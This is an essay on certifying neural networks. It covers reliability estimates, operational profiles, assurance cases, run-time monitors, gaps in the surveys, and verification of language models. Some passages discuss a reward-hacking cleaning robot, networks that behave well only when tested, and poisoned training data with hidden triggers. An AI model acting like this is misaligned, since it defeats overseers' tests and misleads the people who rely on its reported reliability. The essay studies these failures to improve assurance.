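So the assessor has to justify the prior. Zhao and colleagues use inputs along a line to illustrate how a verifier could help. The verifier has proved local robustness in a stretch around some of the inputs, and ε is the share of the line that these stretches leave uncovered. If all points on the line are equally likely and the proved labels are right, the network misclassifies at most that share of inputs. The confidence θ allows for bugs in the verifier and for neighbouring inputs whose correct labels differ. Zhao and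 colleagues consider it an open challenge to put a rigorous number on θ.

The illustration does not apply to pictures. Small balls around known pictures fill almost none of the input space, so no feasible number of proofs would noticeably reduce the uncovered share. The assumption that all inputs are equally likely is also false for pictures.

Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to existing practice, in which an operator may put a system into service with restrictions and relax them as confidence grows. The operator can then accumulate failure-free days, but people are exposed to the system while its reliability is still in doubt.

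### Weighting each region by how often it occurs

A later method uses an "operational profile", which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. It comes from Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. (They are not the Dong and colleagues who studied coverage and robustness.) They divide the input space into m small cells and calculate the probability λ that the network misclassifies the next input:

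λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than this, so that each should have only one correct label.
2. Estimate from the data how often inputs fall in each cell.
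3. Run the network on random inputs from each cell and count the errors. A cell that contains data takes its correct label from them. An empty cell takes the label that the network itself gives most often there. A cell with conflicting labels counts as entirely wrong.
4. Add up the weighted error rates and calculate a margin of error.

A verifier can replace the sampling in the third step. Any part of a cell it cannot prove robust then counts as an error. Dong and colleagues see their estimates as a source of the prior knowledge the Bayesian method needs, but they do not carry out the Bayesian update.

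They tried the method on three artificial datasets in which each input is a point in a square. The first comes from a challenge by the railway company Siemens Mobility, and they divided its square into 62,500 cells.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Plain average over cells | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

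In the Siemens example, weighting raises the estimate because inputs are most common near the boundary between the labels, where the network makes most of its mistakes. But all the estimates are well below the error on test data. If the test data follow the operational profile, that error is a direct estimate of λ, so the two should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that the networks are robust. The rule for empty cells probably also lowers the estimates, since it gives a perfect score to a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell. The discrepancy is largest for the sparse data, as one would expect if the rule were a cause.

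The margin of error also needs checking. For the Siemens example, the published upper bound is 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent. The table gives the variance as 0.000004, and the formula for the bound uses its square root, 0.002, which would put the bound near 0.9 per cent. The published bound makes sense only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation rather than the variance.

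Small cells are impractical for images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues instead compress each image to eight features for handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimate the operational profile from the compressed data. They then test a random selection of norm balls around images they already have, so the result covers only the space around known images.

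They also tested a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss of this size can outweigh the gain in robustness. Reliability in use depends on both precision and robustness, so improving only the robustness figure may make the vehicle less reliable.

### Seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state their assumptions openly and discuss how each could fail.

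| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different labels stay a minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | New data contain a closer pair, so the cells were too large |
| The data represent future use | The maker collected equal numbers of each class, although some are rare in use |
| Every input in a cell has the same correct label | A cell crosses a boundary, and some wrong answers count as right |
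| The network does better than random guessing in every cell | Where it does very badly, its own wrong answer becomes the reference |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Lighting or weather favours the part of the cell with most errors |
| The estimates for all the cells are independent | Mistakes in the estimates add up, and the margin of error is too narrow |
| For pictures, the choice of which balls to test is the main source of uncertainty | The margin of error omits mistakes in the profile and in the error rates |

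The Bayesian method also assumes that each use of the system is independent of the others, and that the failure rate and operational profile stay constant.

A wrong profile does the most damage, because even knowing the exact error rate in every cell cannot correct for it. Suppose a network's errors depend only on the light.

| Conditions | Error rate | Expected share of use | Actual share of use |
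|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 80% |
| Dusk | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10% |
| Night | 1 in 50 | 1% | 10% |

The expected shares give an overall error rate of 0.00038, and the actual shares give 0.00218, nearly six times as high. More testing within each condition would not have revealed the problem.

A maker who notices the change can recalculate the total in minutes. Conditions missing from the data are harder to deal with. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 inputs and always causes an error adds 0.0001 to the error rate, yet a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Dong and colleagues suggest adjusting the data with expert knowledge and records from similar products, then estimating the profile again during operation and watching for sudden changes. This monitoring does not require labels for the new inputs, so it takes much less work than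 repeating the tests.

### From a misclassification to an accident

A wrong label causes harm only when something acts on it, so Dong and colleagues trace the consequences with two established safety analysis methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of experts applies guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to the connections between a system's parts and asks what would follow from each fault. Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident.

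Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. If its network misclassifies an object, the software that avoids obstacles receives a wrong value, and the vehicle may come too close to the equipment it is inspecting. Engineers can work down the tree from a tolerable probability of this accident to derive the classifier's maximum error rate. Someone still has to decide what probability is tolerable. French railway law, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues propose the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but they expect a lack of data on that performance.

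Fault trees often include backups, which lower the estimated chance of system failure. If a camera network and a sonar each fail on one demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one in 10,000. If half the camera's failures happen in conditions that also make the sonar fail, both fail on one demand in 200. Zhao and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence because a demand that is hard for one channel is often hard for the other.

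### Assurance cases

An assurance case brings such calculations together in one argument. It starts from a top claim, for instance that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, and divides this into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. British regulation of nuclear energy makes assurance cases for safety mandatory. In the template that Dong and colleagues propose, the argument runs roughly as follows:

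- The vehicle is acceptably safe because it meets all its safety requirements.
- The requirements are complete because the team has identified the hazards systematically.
- The vehicle meets its numerical requirements if each component stays below the failure rate derived from the fault tree.
- The classifier stays below its rate according to the weighted sum over the cells.

Each step needs its own justification. The last step rests on the seven assumptions, and an assessor can challenge them one at a time, which is the main advantage over a bare reliability figure. A robustness proof enters near the bottom of the argument, as evidence about a few cells. If the proof is wrong, the assessor can see which claims above it lose their support.

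The template is far from a finished case. Dong and colleagues develop the argument only for classification, leaving to future work the vehicle's ability to locate objects, detect them in time and track them. They also leave several general claims undeveloped, and some of these would need expert judgement in each application.

### Reasoning about the parts separately

Huang and colleagues recommend compositional reasoning, in which engineers analyse each component separately and then combine the results. In the "assume-guarantee" form, engineers analyse one component on the assumption that another has a certain property, which must be shown separately. For example, one engineer might prove that a car stops in time if its perception software reports every obstacle at least 50 metres ahead. If another shows that the software does so in all permitted conditions, it follows that the car stops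 in time in those conditions.

The first proof uses ordinary physics and control theory. The second is difficult because perception is hard to specify. A proof of local robustness cannot replace the second proof, because it gives the controller no guarantee about the obstacle in the next picture.

Searching for failures of the combined system is easier than proving that it has none. Huang and colleagues describe a compositional framework from 2017 that looks for violations of system-level rules in machines with learned components. The framework can find a dangerous scenario but cannot prove that there is none. The French industrial working group's white paper, by Delseny and colleagues, also concentrates on the network and discusses system-level questions only in its part on resilience.

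### Monitors that work while the system runs

A run-time monitor checks a network while it is in use and switches to a simpler system when it detects a problem. Huang and colleagues think monitors are important because distributional shift is common and developers can't verify everything in advance. They want monitors to catch inputs that are far from the training data but that the network still classifies with high confidence. One proposal adds a "dustbin" class for such inputs, and another compares the network's activation patterns with those seen in training. Huang and colleagues consider what to monitor an open question.

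Monitors could reduce the need to certify the network itself. Tambon and colleagues describe a proposal to certify only the fault-recovery mechanism around the network, but point out that this helps only if the monitor is easier to certify than the network. A speed limiter is easier because it follows one simple rule. A detector of unfamiliar images may itself be a neural network, in which case it has the same problems as the network it monitors.

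The testing arithmetic applies to monitors too. Suppose a system would fail once in 1,000 days without a monitor. The monitor must catch nine failures out of ten to reduce this to once in 10,000 days. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence requires the monitor to catch 29 failures in a row, because one that catches exactly nine in ten would do so less than 5 per cent of the time. At one failure per 1,000 days, this takes about 29,000 days of ordinary operation, almost as long as testing the whole system. The maker can save time by provoking failures in a simulator, but the result then depends on how closely the simulated failures resemble real ones.

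Evidence about detectors of unfamiliar inputs was weak when Tambon and colleagues reviewed it. Researchers usually trained a network on one dataset and checked whether the detector rejected pictures from a quite different one. This helps compare detectors, but it doesn't establish a limit on how often a detector will miss an unfamiliar input in use. Tambon and colleagues wanted guarantees on such misses, but nobody had yet developed them.

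### How far the literature had joined the pieces

Tambon and colleagues searched for papers from January 2015 to September 2020 and found 13,464 records, 11,912 of them in Google Scholar. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant titles, 1,463 were left. Two reviewers judged these independently, discussed 300 disagreements and accepted 249. Further reading and quality checks reduced the number to 213, and four more papers from reference lists brought it to 217.

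The survey sorts the papers into six categories: robustness, uncertainty (whether a model can detect when it lacks a reliable answer), explainability, verification (which includes testing), safe reinforcement learning, and direct certification (proposals for a whole certification process).

Only 14 papers fell into the last category. Most of them adapted existing ideas, such as assurance cases or the car standard ISO 26262, and there were few if any detailed case studies. The count may be somewhat low because Tambon and colleagues excluded position papers and research proposals, which might well outline a whole process.

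Industry took part in about 40 per cent of the 217 papers, but the experiments often bore little resemblance to its products. Only about a fifth of the datasets related to aviation or driving. The most common were general image collections such as MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. ACAS Xu was close to a standard test for aviation, but driving had no equivalent. Tambon and colleagues had included transport terms in their searches, so their choice of search terms does not explain the shortage of transport datasets.

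Tambon and colleagues also found that researchers mostly studied the categories separately. This matters for a claim about a whole system, because safeguards can fail together. In one study they cite, altered inputs from outside the training distribution got past both the detectors for unfamiliar inputs and the detectors for adversarial examples. An assurance case that treated the two as independent protections would have been wrong. They also point out that developers may train a network for robustness and good uncertainty estimates at once, without knowing how the two aims interact.

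### Do standards accept robustness proofs?

At least one published standard covers formal methods for neural networks. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (24029-2, 2023) explains how to select, apply and manage these methods to prove robustness properties. It covers solvers, abstract interpretation and reachability analysis, and their use from a network's design through its operation. According to its introduction, statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its level of performance, but proving this requires some form of formal analysis. The standard is voluntary and covers only methodology, so an authority would still have to decide how robust a product needs to be.

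In aviation, *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a research partnership between EASA, the European aviation regulator, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. They investigated using formal methods as part of "learning assurance", EASA's framework for developing learned components, but the project did not approve a product. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes several areas that need more research to find workable ways of meeting the agency's objectives. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a process standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes the standard as a draft, with publication planned for June 2026. EUROCAE lists a supporting document for June 2027.

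## What do the surveys leave out?

An assurance case covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and anyone who takes their list of hazards from the surveys will miss several. The table shows how two of the broadest surveys treat ten topics. "Body" means the main text discusses the topic, even if briefly. "Future work" means the topic appears only among the challenges for later research.

| Topic | Huang and colleagues | Tambon and colleagues |
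|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Future work | Body |
| Uncertainty about an answer | Future work | Body |
| Reinforcement learning | Future work | Body (24 papers) |
| Sequences of decisions | Future work | Body (within reinforcement learning) |
| Data poisoning | Body (one paragraph) | Absent (security excluded) |
| Fairness | Body (two testing tools) | Body (one method) |
| Privacy | Absent | Absent (excluded) |
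| Wrong training objective | Future work (one remark) | Body |
| Human use | Future work | Body (one paper, in passing) |
| Different behaviour when tested | Absent | Absent |

### Gaps that another survey partly fills

A reinforcement learning system usually stores its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, in an ordinary neural network. Huang and colleagues point out that existing techniques can therefore check the network's response to a single observation. But the system is trained to maximise rewards summed over many steps, so whole sequences of observations and actions need checking. Huang and colleagues knew of a few attacks on such systems, most of them extensions of FGSM, and of less work on verification, testing or interpretability.

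Tambon and colleagues found 24 papers on making these systems safe. Four add a safety layer after the learned policy. In one, an optimiser corrects the policy's choices as a simulated car merges into traffic, and a separate check looks for collisions. The collision rate fell almost to zero over the chosen time horizon, but the researchers did not compare the method with alternatives or test it on real traffic data. Four more estimate the system's uncertainty so that it can act cautiously. The other 16 seek guarantees for controllers, some using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step and so proves that the system will settle at its target. Most of these guarantees covered toy problems or simple control tasks.

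Tambon and colleagues also cover uncertainty, which they criticise Zhang and Li for omitting. They distinguish noise in the data, such as a blurred camera image, from uncertainty caused by limited data, such as too few photographs taken at night. More photographs reduce only the second kind. A network can estimate the noise by outputting a variance with each prediction, and an engineer can send high-variance cases to a backup system. There was no general way to tell whether such estimates reliably indicated the network's mistakes.

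Data poisoning means corrupting a network's training data. Huang and colleagues describe a version in which an attacker adds examples equal to a share ε of the training set, and the developer unknowingly trains on everything. With 50,000 photographs and an ε of 2 per cent, the attacker adds 1,000. A later proof of local robustness around clean photographs may not reveal the damage, because the network may respond to the attacker's pattern only in other parts of the input space. Tambon and colleagues exclude security on the grounds that it matters for all systems, not just learned ones. That is a weak reason for leaving out poisoning, which exploits the learning itself.

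Neither survey in the table covers privacy, but Zhang and colleagues give a standard definition of it called differential privacy. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr(A(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D₂) ∈ S)

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. This guarantee concerns the training procedure, so a verifier that receives only the finished weights cannot check it. Zhang and colleagues note that most research was about building private systems, and little of it was about detecting violations.

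### People and tests

Huang and colleagues observe that all the techniques they review work by raising people's confidence in networks. They add that trust changes as people use a system, but they don't discuss this further. These changes matter for certification because ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by how well a driver could control the outcome. A driver who has come to trust the car may watch the road less, which would make the rating too optimistic. Borg and colleagues describe a US Air Force study that listed communication between operator and machine, including the hand-off of control, among four enduring problems in certifying autonomous systems.

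Neither of the two surveys in the table covers systems that behave well only during testing. In 2015, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with conventional software that detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. A neural network could learn similar behaviour without anyone planning it. If simulated test scenes lack the sensor noise of real ones, training might produce a network that responds well to clean images and badly to noisy ones.

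More tests of the same kind would not expose the switch, however many neurons they covered, and would inflate a reliability estimate. A proof is harder to evade because it covers every input in its region, whether or not the input resembles a test. But the region would have to include the inputs the system receives in use, and verifiers can seldom handle regions that large for a neural network that processes camera images.

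### A robust policy with the wrong goal

The most serious omission is the possibility that the requirement itself is wrong. A learned system reaches a certifier in four steps:

1. People want a certain result.
2. Someone expresses it as labels, a loss function, a reward or a written requirement.
3. Training produces a network that fits the labels, loss or reward more or less well.
4. The certifier compares the network with the written requirement.

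The fourth step can reveal a mistake made in the third, but usually not one made in the second, because the certifier uses the requirement as the standard of correctness.

A cleaning robot makes a good example. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) use one throughout *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research problems, and they suggest that such a robot might switch off its vision so as not to see any mess. Suppose the designer wants a clean floor and gives the robot one point for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt. A point one minute later is worth only 0.9 times as much. If the clean view begins after t minutes, the total reward is

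0.9ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ⁺¹ + 0.9ᵗ⁺² + … = 10 × 0.9ᵗ

Let d be the amount of dirt, from 0 to 1, and let cleaning take 10d minutes. Turning the camera to the wall takes one minute. On a floor with d = 0.5, cleaning earns 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, while turning the camera earns 10 × 0.9, or 9, so training that works perfectly will produce a robot that turns the camera to the wall.

This policy is also robust. Cleaning is the better choice only when d is below 0.1, so at d = 0.5 no sensor error smaller than 0.4 changes the decision. A verifier would prove this easily, and an attacker limited to changes below 0.4 would fail. A tester who uses the reward to decide which answers are correct would find no errors. A Lyapunov function would prove only that the robot reliably reaches the target someone gave it.

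An explanation is more likely to expose the fault. If an analyst reports that more dirt makes the robot favour the wall more strongly, anyone who knows what the robot is for will see the problem. A tester who watches the robot instead of its score will see it too. In both cases, a person knows the real goal, which the formal requirement does not capture. This works for a robot in a room, but it is much harder if the policy is complex or its effects take years to appear.

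Some of the methods in Tambon and colleagues' category of safe reinforcement learning add constraints as a second requirement alongside the reward. Each constraint blocks a shortcut that someone foresaw. For example, a rule that the camera must face the floor would stop the robot from turning to the wall. But if the robot can sweep the dirt under a carpet in two minutes, it earns a reward of 8.1, which is still more than it would get for cleaning.

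Comparing two independent statements of the goal can sometimes reveal a mistake in either. Katz and colleagues found a mistaken rule this way when they checked the collision-avoidance networks. They would have found nothing if someone had derived the rule from the networks' own training data.

### Where the surveys come close

Huang and colleagues define erroneous behaviour by comparing the network with a human judge, so their definition would include the robot's mistake. But they then replace the judge with a distance measure, which doesn't capture the wrong goal. They also set aside errors made by the people who label data, arguing that these belong to the "Bayes error", the part of the error that no classifier can remove. This argument works for random mistakes, but if labellers consistently mark people in wheelchairs as vehicles, a network can reproduce their labels perfectly and still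 be wrong about every wheelchair user. Better instructions to the labellers would remove this error.

Their one remark about objectives comes from the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who argued that people ask for explanations when the formal training objective does not reflect the real consequences of using a system. Huang and colleagues apply this to perception, where they attribute the mismatch to the difference between the distance measures used in training and how people tell objects apart. This kind of mismatch would not explain the cleaning robot.

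Standards writers had stated the problem more directly. Tambon and colleagues describe three "overarching properties" that the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed as an alternative to its usual software standard. Intent requires the defined behaviour to be correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Correctness requires the product to match the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Acceptability requires anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour to have no unacceptable effect on safety. The cleaning robot satisfies correctness but not intent. A hidden response to a planted pattern would violate acceptability. The proposal has no clear checklist, so it is hard to enforce, and few seem to have adopted it.

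Tambon and colleagues draw a similar lesson from ISO/PAS 21448, that an algorithm can work as trained and still not as its makers intended. They mention both documents as background, and none of their six categories of technique is about checking intent. Aerospace researchers had also worried about requirements. According to Borg and colleagues, a report for NASA on adaptive systems said the hardest certification challenge was writing requirements that completely describe the behaviour. But a requirement can be complete and precise and still describe the wrong thing, without the visible gaps that would prompt a reviewer to ask about it.

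### What alignment researchers put on the list

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared two and a half years before the first version of the Huang survey, and it lists wrong objectives and dangerous exploration alongside robustness. The table compares its five problems with what the certification surveys cover.

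| Problem | Example with the cleaning robot | Nearest topic in the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that path is faster | Safety constraints, if someone thinks of the vase |
| Reward hacking | It avoids seeing the mess | None |
| Scalable oversight | It must learn which objects to throw away without asking about each one | The cost of a human oracle |
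| Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Safe reinforcement learning |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from an office in a factory | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Amodei and colleagues trace the first two problems to a wrong objective, and the third to an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often. The last two can arise even if the objective is right. Huang and colleagues cite the paper only for the last problem, as one of several sources on finding inputs for which a network should not be confident.

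Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, argues in a 2018 post called *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* that good average performance is not enough if a powerful system could do irreversible damage in a single failure. He considers three of the survey's techniques, adversarial training, verification and interpretability, as ways to prevent such failures, including rare ones.

This purpose changes what the techniques must show. Under local robustness, any change of label within the norm ball is a violation, whether the network confuses two breeds of dog or overlooks a pedestrian. Under Christiano's aim, the first mistake is acceptable, but the second must not happen on any input, including inputs far from every known photograph. An attacker looking for catastrophic behaviour therefore has a much larger space to search, and a verifier needs a definition of catastrophe. That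 definition is easier to write than a description of everything people want from a system, but it can still be wrong.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) later divided the field into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which concerns the wider setting in which people operate AI systems, including cyberattacks. Most of the techniques in the Huang survey would fall under robustness and monitoring. Nicholas Carlini had also co-written the attacks that broke many of the defences in that survey, so the groups researching robustness and alignment overlapped.

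### The case for the narrower scope

A survey of certification techniques can reasonably take requirements as given. A claim such as "no pixel change below 0.01 alters this label" is precise enough for an outsider to check. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a system has the right goal. An authority that demanded one would have to reject every product or accept arguments it could not examine. Conventional engineering also uses separate methods to check whether the requirements are right (hazard analysis) and whether the product meets them (verification).

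The narrow scope suits perception especially well. Traffic law defines what a stop sign means, so a sign classifier's task is stable and its makers rarely disagree about the correct answer. If engineers then write the braking rule as ordinary code, a reviewer can read the machine's goal there. Tambon and colleagues report that one study of ISO 26262 advises against end-to-end systems, which use learning for everything from the camera to the steering wheel. The study gives this advice because retraining changes the component, but following it also keeps goals out of the learned weights.

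However, even a perception component can have a poor objective. In Borg and colleagues' workshops, carmakers discussed a camera that detects animals on the road. A missed animal can cause a collision, and a false alarm can make the car brake and be hit from behind. The table compares two hypothetical detectors on 10,000 pictures, weighting a missed animal 20 times as heavily as a false alarm.

| Detector | Animals missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
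|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 90 | 99.0% | 290 |
| Second | 50 | 10 | 99.4% | 1,010 |

A maker who optimises accuracy will choose the second detector, which does more than three times as much harm. The maker can easily fix this by including the costs in the training objective once someone has stated them. The argument for the narrow scope is weaker for systems that choose their own sequences of actions, because their designers cannot list every outcome and assign it a cost.

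Reviewers of techniques who leave requirements to hazard analysis also assume that safety engineers are specifying them, but Borg and colleagues found no solutions for specification. If safety engineers have no method for learned systems, the requirements go unspecified.

### How far the two literatures overlap

Borg and colleagues provide a small, direct test of how well the two literatures fit together. Their 14 starting papers included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on alignment. They chose the survey to add "a more philosophical perspective on safety". They also planned to sort the challenges in their collection by the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but dropped the scheme because it did not cover the range of papers they had selected.

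They created seven categories of their own instead. In the resulting table of challenges, *Concrete Problems* appears only under robustness, although most of it concerns other topics. The institute's survey does not appear under any challenge or solution. This is partly because the selection rules admitted only papers on checking or analysing the safety of autonomous machines, which would have excluded most alignment papers however often engineers cited them.

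The Huang survey cites work by Jacob Steinhardt on certified defences and by Chris Olah on visualising what networks have learned. Both researchers also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, but the survey draws on their technical results without taking up the question of objectives.

Two studies review AI safety research more broadly. In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) analysed publication data and found a marked rise in research since 2015. They identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic and listed explainability among the open technical problems. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) systematically reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research and found a large body of practical work on current systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability. They argue that AI safety extends older traditions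 of engineering safety.

The overlap is therefore uneven. Researchers who map AI safety include robustness and explanation, while the certification surveys hardly mention objectives. Both maps depend on what their makers count as AI safety, and neither study was designed to count citations between certification surveys and alignment papers. A robustness paper can appear in both literatures even if its authors have never read alignment research.

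## Does the approach carry over to large language models and agents?

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) is an attempt to extend the first survey's approach to large language models and the agents built on them. These systems can do more than a pedestrian detector, which has one task and a short list of labels. A large language model accepts any text and replies with text, and an agent can also run programs and use websites.

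### The 2023 successor

The new framework has four techniques. Falsification and evaluation uses red teams, benchmarks and statistical tests to look for failures. Verification tries to prove that there are none. Run-time monitoring checks a model while it is in use. Regulation and ethical use deals with what technical methods cannot prevent, since it may be impossible to build a language model that nobody can misuse. Explanation, which was half of the original formula for trustworthiness, is still in the framework beside falsification, but the only discussion of it is a short subsection at the end of the chapter on regulation.

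The group expected white-box methods to work badly on models as large as large language models and recommended black-box ones. In 2023 it knew of no research on verifying these models, so much of the survey describes methods for image classifiers and smaller language models that others might extend. One suggestion is to compress a model until a verifier can handle it, but a proof about the compressed copy would not cover the original.

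The 2023 survey also stresses that a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. The network computes a fixed function that maps a text to a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Replies vary because a program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A requirement such as "the reply contains no private address" therefore has a definite probability of being met for each prompt, and a certifier can try to bound it.

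A certificate might not stay valid for long, however. The survey cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which found that the behaviour of such a service can change significantly within a few months, so a certificate for the March version would not apply to the June version.

### What is a small change to a text?

Local robustness is defined over a region of similar inputs, such as a norm ball. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49 or 0.51, but the word "safe" cannot be changed by a small numerical amount, so researchers have tried several replacements for the norm ball.

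Some verification methods for text use a list of permitted word substitutions. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, the sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. That is too many to test individually, but a verifier can enclose them all in one set of bounds. The guarantee covers only substitutions on the list, not paraphrases that rearrange the sentence.

Others measure distance in embedding space. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a verifier can put an ordinary norm ball around that list. Almost none of the points in the ball correspond to a word. Words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences, as "good" and "bad" do, so a large ball may contain a word that ought to change the answer.

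The simplest measure counts the words that differ, as L0 does for pixels. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, used it to certify GPT-3.5 without access to its weights. Their method adapts randomised smoothing by hiding random words instead of adding noise, then taking a vote over many versions of the text. Suppose a sentence has n words, the program leaves s of them visible, and an attacker has changed d. If none of the changed words is visible, the altered sentence looks the same as the original. The share of votes for any label can therefore shift by at most

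Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The table applies this to a ten-word sentence with two visible words and two possible labels.

| Words changed | Largest shift Δ | Share of votes the label needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | More than 70% |
| 2 | 0.38 | More than 88% |
| 3 | 0.53 | No share is enough |

If five words stay visible, a single change can shift half the votes, and no certificate is possible. The model therefore has to classify text from fragments for a guarantee to hold.

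*CluCERT* fills the gaps with similar words and also scales Δ down by an estimate of how stable the answers are. At 95 per cent confidence, the average certified distance was 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. These distances apply to a vote over altered versions of a shortened text, not to GPT-3.5's own reply to the full text. The proof requires the filled-in words to depend only on the visible ones, but the paper describes them as substitutes for the hidden words, so an attacker's word might affect the vote even when hidden.

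For mathematics problems, it is doubtful that a model should keep the same answer whenever one word changes, since changing "three apples" to "four apples" should change the answer. If a certificate guaranteed the same answer under every one-word change, it would prove that a model that solved the original problem gets the new one wrong.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, tested two earlier smoothing methods on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. On film reviews, standard attacks found counterexamples to more than 30 per cent of the certificates. They attribute these failures to small input changes that switch the model to different subnetworks. Their own method also certifies the choice of subnetworks, and it cut the violations to zero in at least one experiment.

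That explanation is not convincing, because smoothing works for any function, including one that switches between subnetworks. Violations should have been rare if the proof's conditions had held. Some other condition probably failed, or the attacks may have targeted the model without its smoothing vote. Either way, a user should attack a certified model before relying on the certificate.

### Proofs from the weights

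Verifiers that analyse a model's weights have made progress since 2023, but only on small transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains that exact solvers do not work on standard transformers because two of their operations involve exponentials and divisions, which linear arithmetic cannot express exactly. Verifiers must use bounds on these operations instead.

Attention, the part of a transformer that relates the tokens of a text to one another, adds another difficulty. It multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If q and k each lie between 0 and 1, two linear lower bounds on their product are

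qk ≥ 0

qk ≥ q + k − 1

If q and k are both between 0 and 1, their product is at least 0 and at least q + k − 1. When both are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the second bound is closer, at 0.8. When both are 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the first bound is closer, because the second is −0.8. The larger of the two bounds is always ReLU(q + k − 1). *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses this fact to apply techniques developed for ReLU networks to attention.

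They tested their method on ten models, with up to six layers, that judge whether a review is positive. In each of 1,400 tasks, the method tried to prove that a model's judgement would stay the same when one word moved anywhere within a ball in embedding space. The more precise version of the method could prove this for balls up to 3.6 times as large as the previous best method could. It took about 16 minutes on average for the six-layer model on one dataset, compared with 11 seconds for the older method. Liu and colleagues say the verification of transformers is still at a very early stage.

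Results on images are similar. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) raised the share of Fashion-MNIST images (small pictures of clothes) certified at a distance of 0.02 from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent. The pessimism of 2023 about white-box methods has so far been justified for language models with billions of parameters.

### Coverage of a language model

Measuring coverage takes less computation than proving a property, because most criteria need only one run of the model per test. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried seven criteria on language models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. They left out sign-sign coverage, Sun, Huang and colleagues' adaptation of the aviation rule, because comparing every pair of tests takes too much computation.

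Researchers altered sentences and compared how much coverage was added by those that made the model err and those that did not. If coverage detected errors, the first group should have added noticeably more. The difference was only 0.32 per cent, so nearly all the extra coverage came from the sentences being new.

Coverage was a better measure of variety, rising as expected with a wider spread of sentences in 26 of 33 configurations and with a more even mix of categories in 30. Using coverage to guide the search for failures increased the number found by only 3.35 or 4.56 per cent (the paper gives both figures). As with image classifiers, a tester could use coverage to notice that a test suite lacks variety, but not to argue that few errors remain.

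### A certificate over a distribution of prompts

A certifier can also replace the norm ball with a probability distribution over prompts. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a program that draws N independent prompts, counts the k acceptable replies, and calculates a range for the true probability of an acceptable reply. They consider this the strongest kind of guarantee attainable for language models in real use.

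Such a distribution can describe changes that have no natural size in pixels or words. *Lumos* is a programming language for defining distributions, and one program written in it generates driving scenes. On these scenes, Qwen-VL, a model that takes both images and text as input, gave safe answers at most 10 per cent of the time for right turns in the rain. The first Huang survey used rain as an example of a dangerous change but had no region that could express it.

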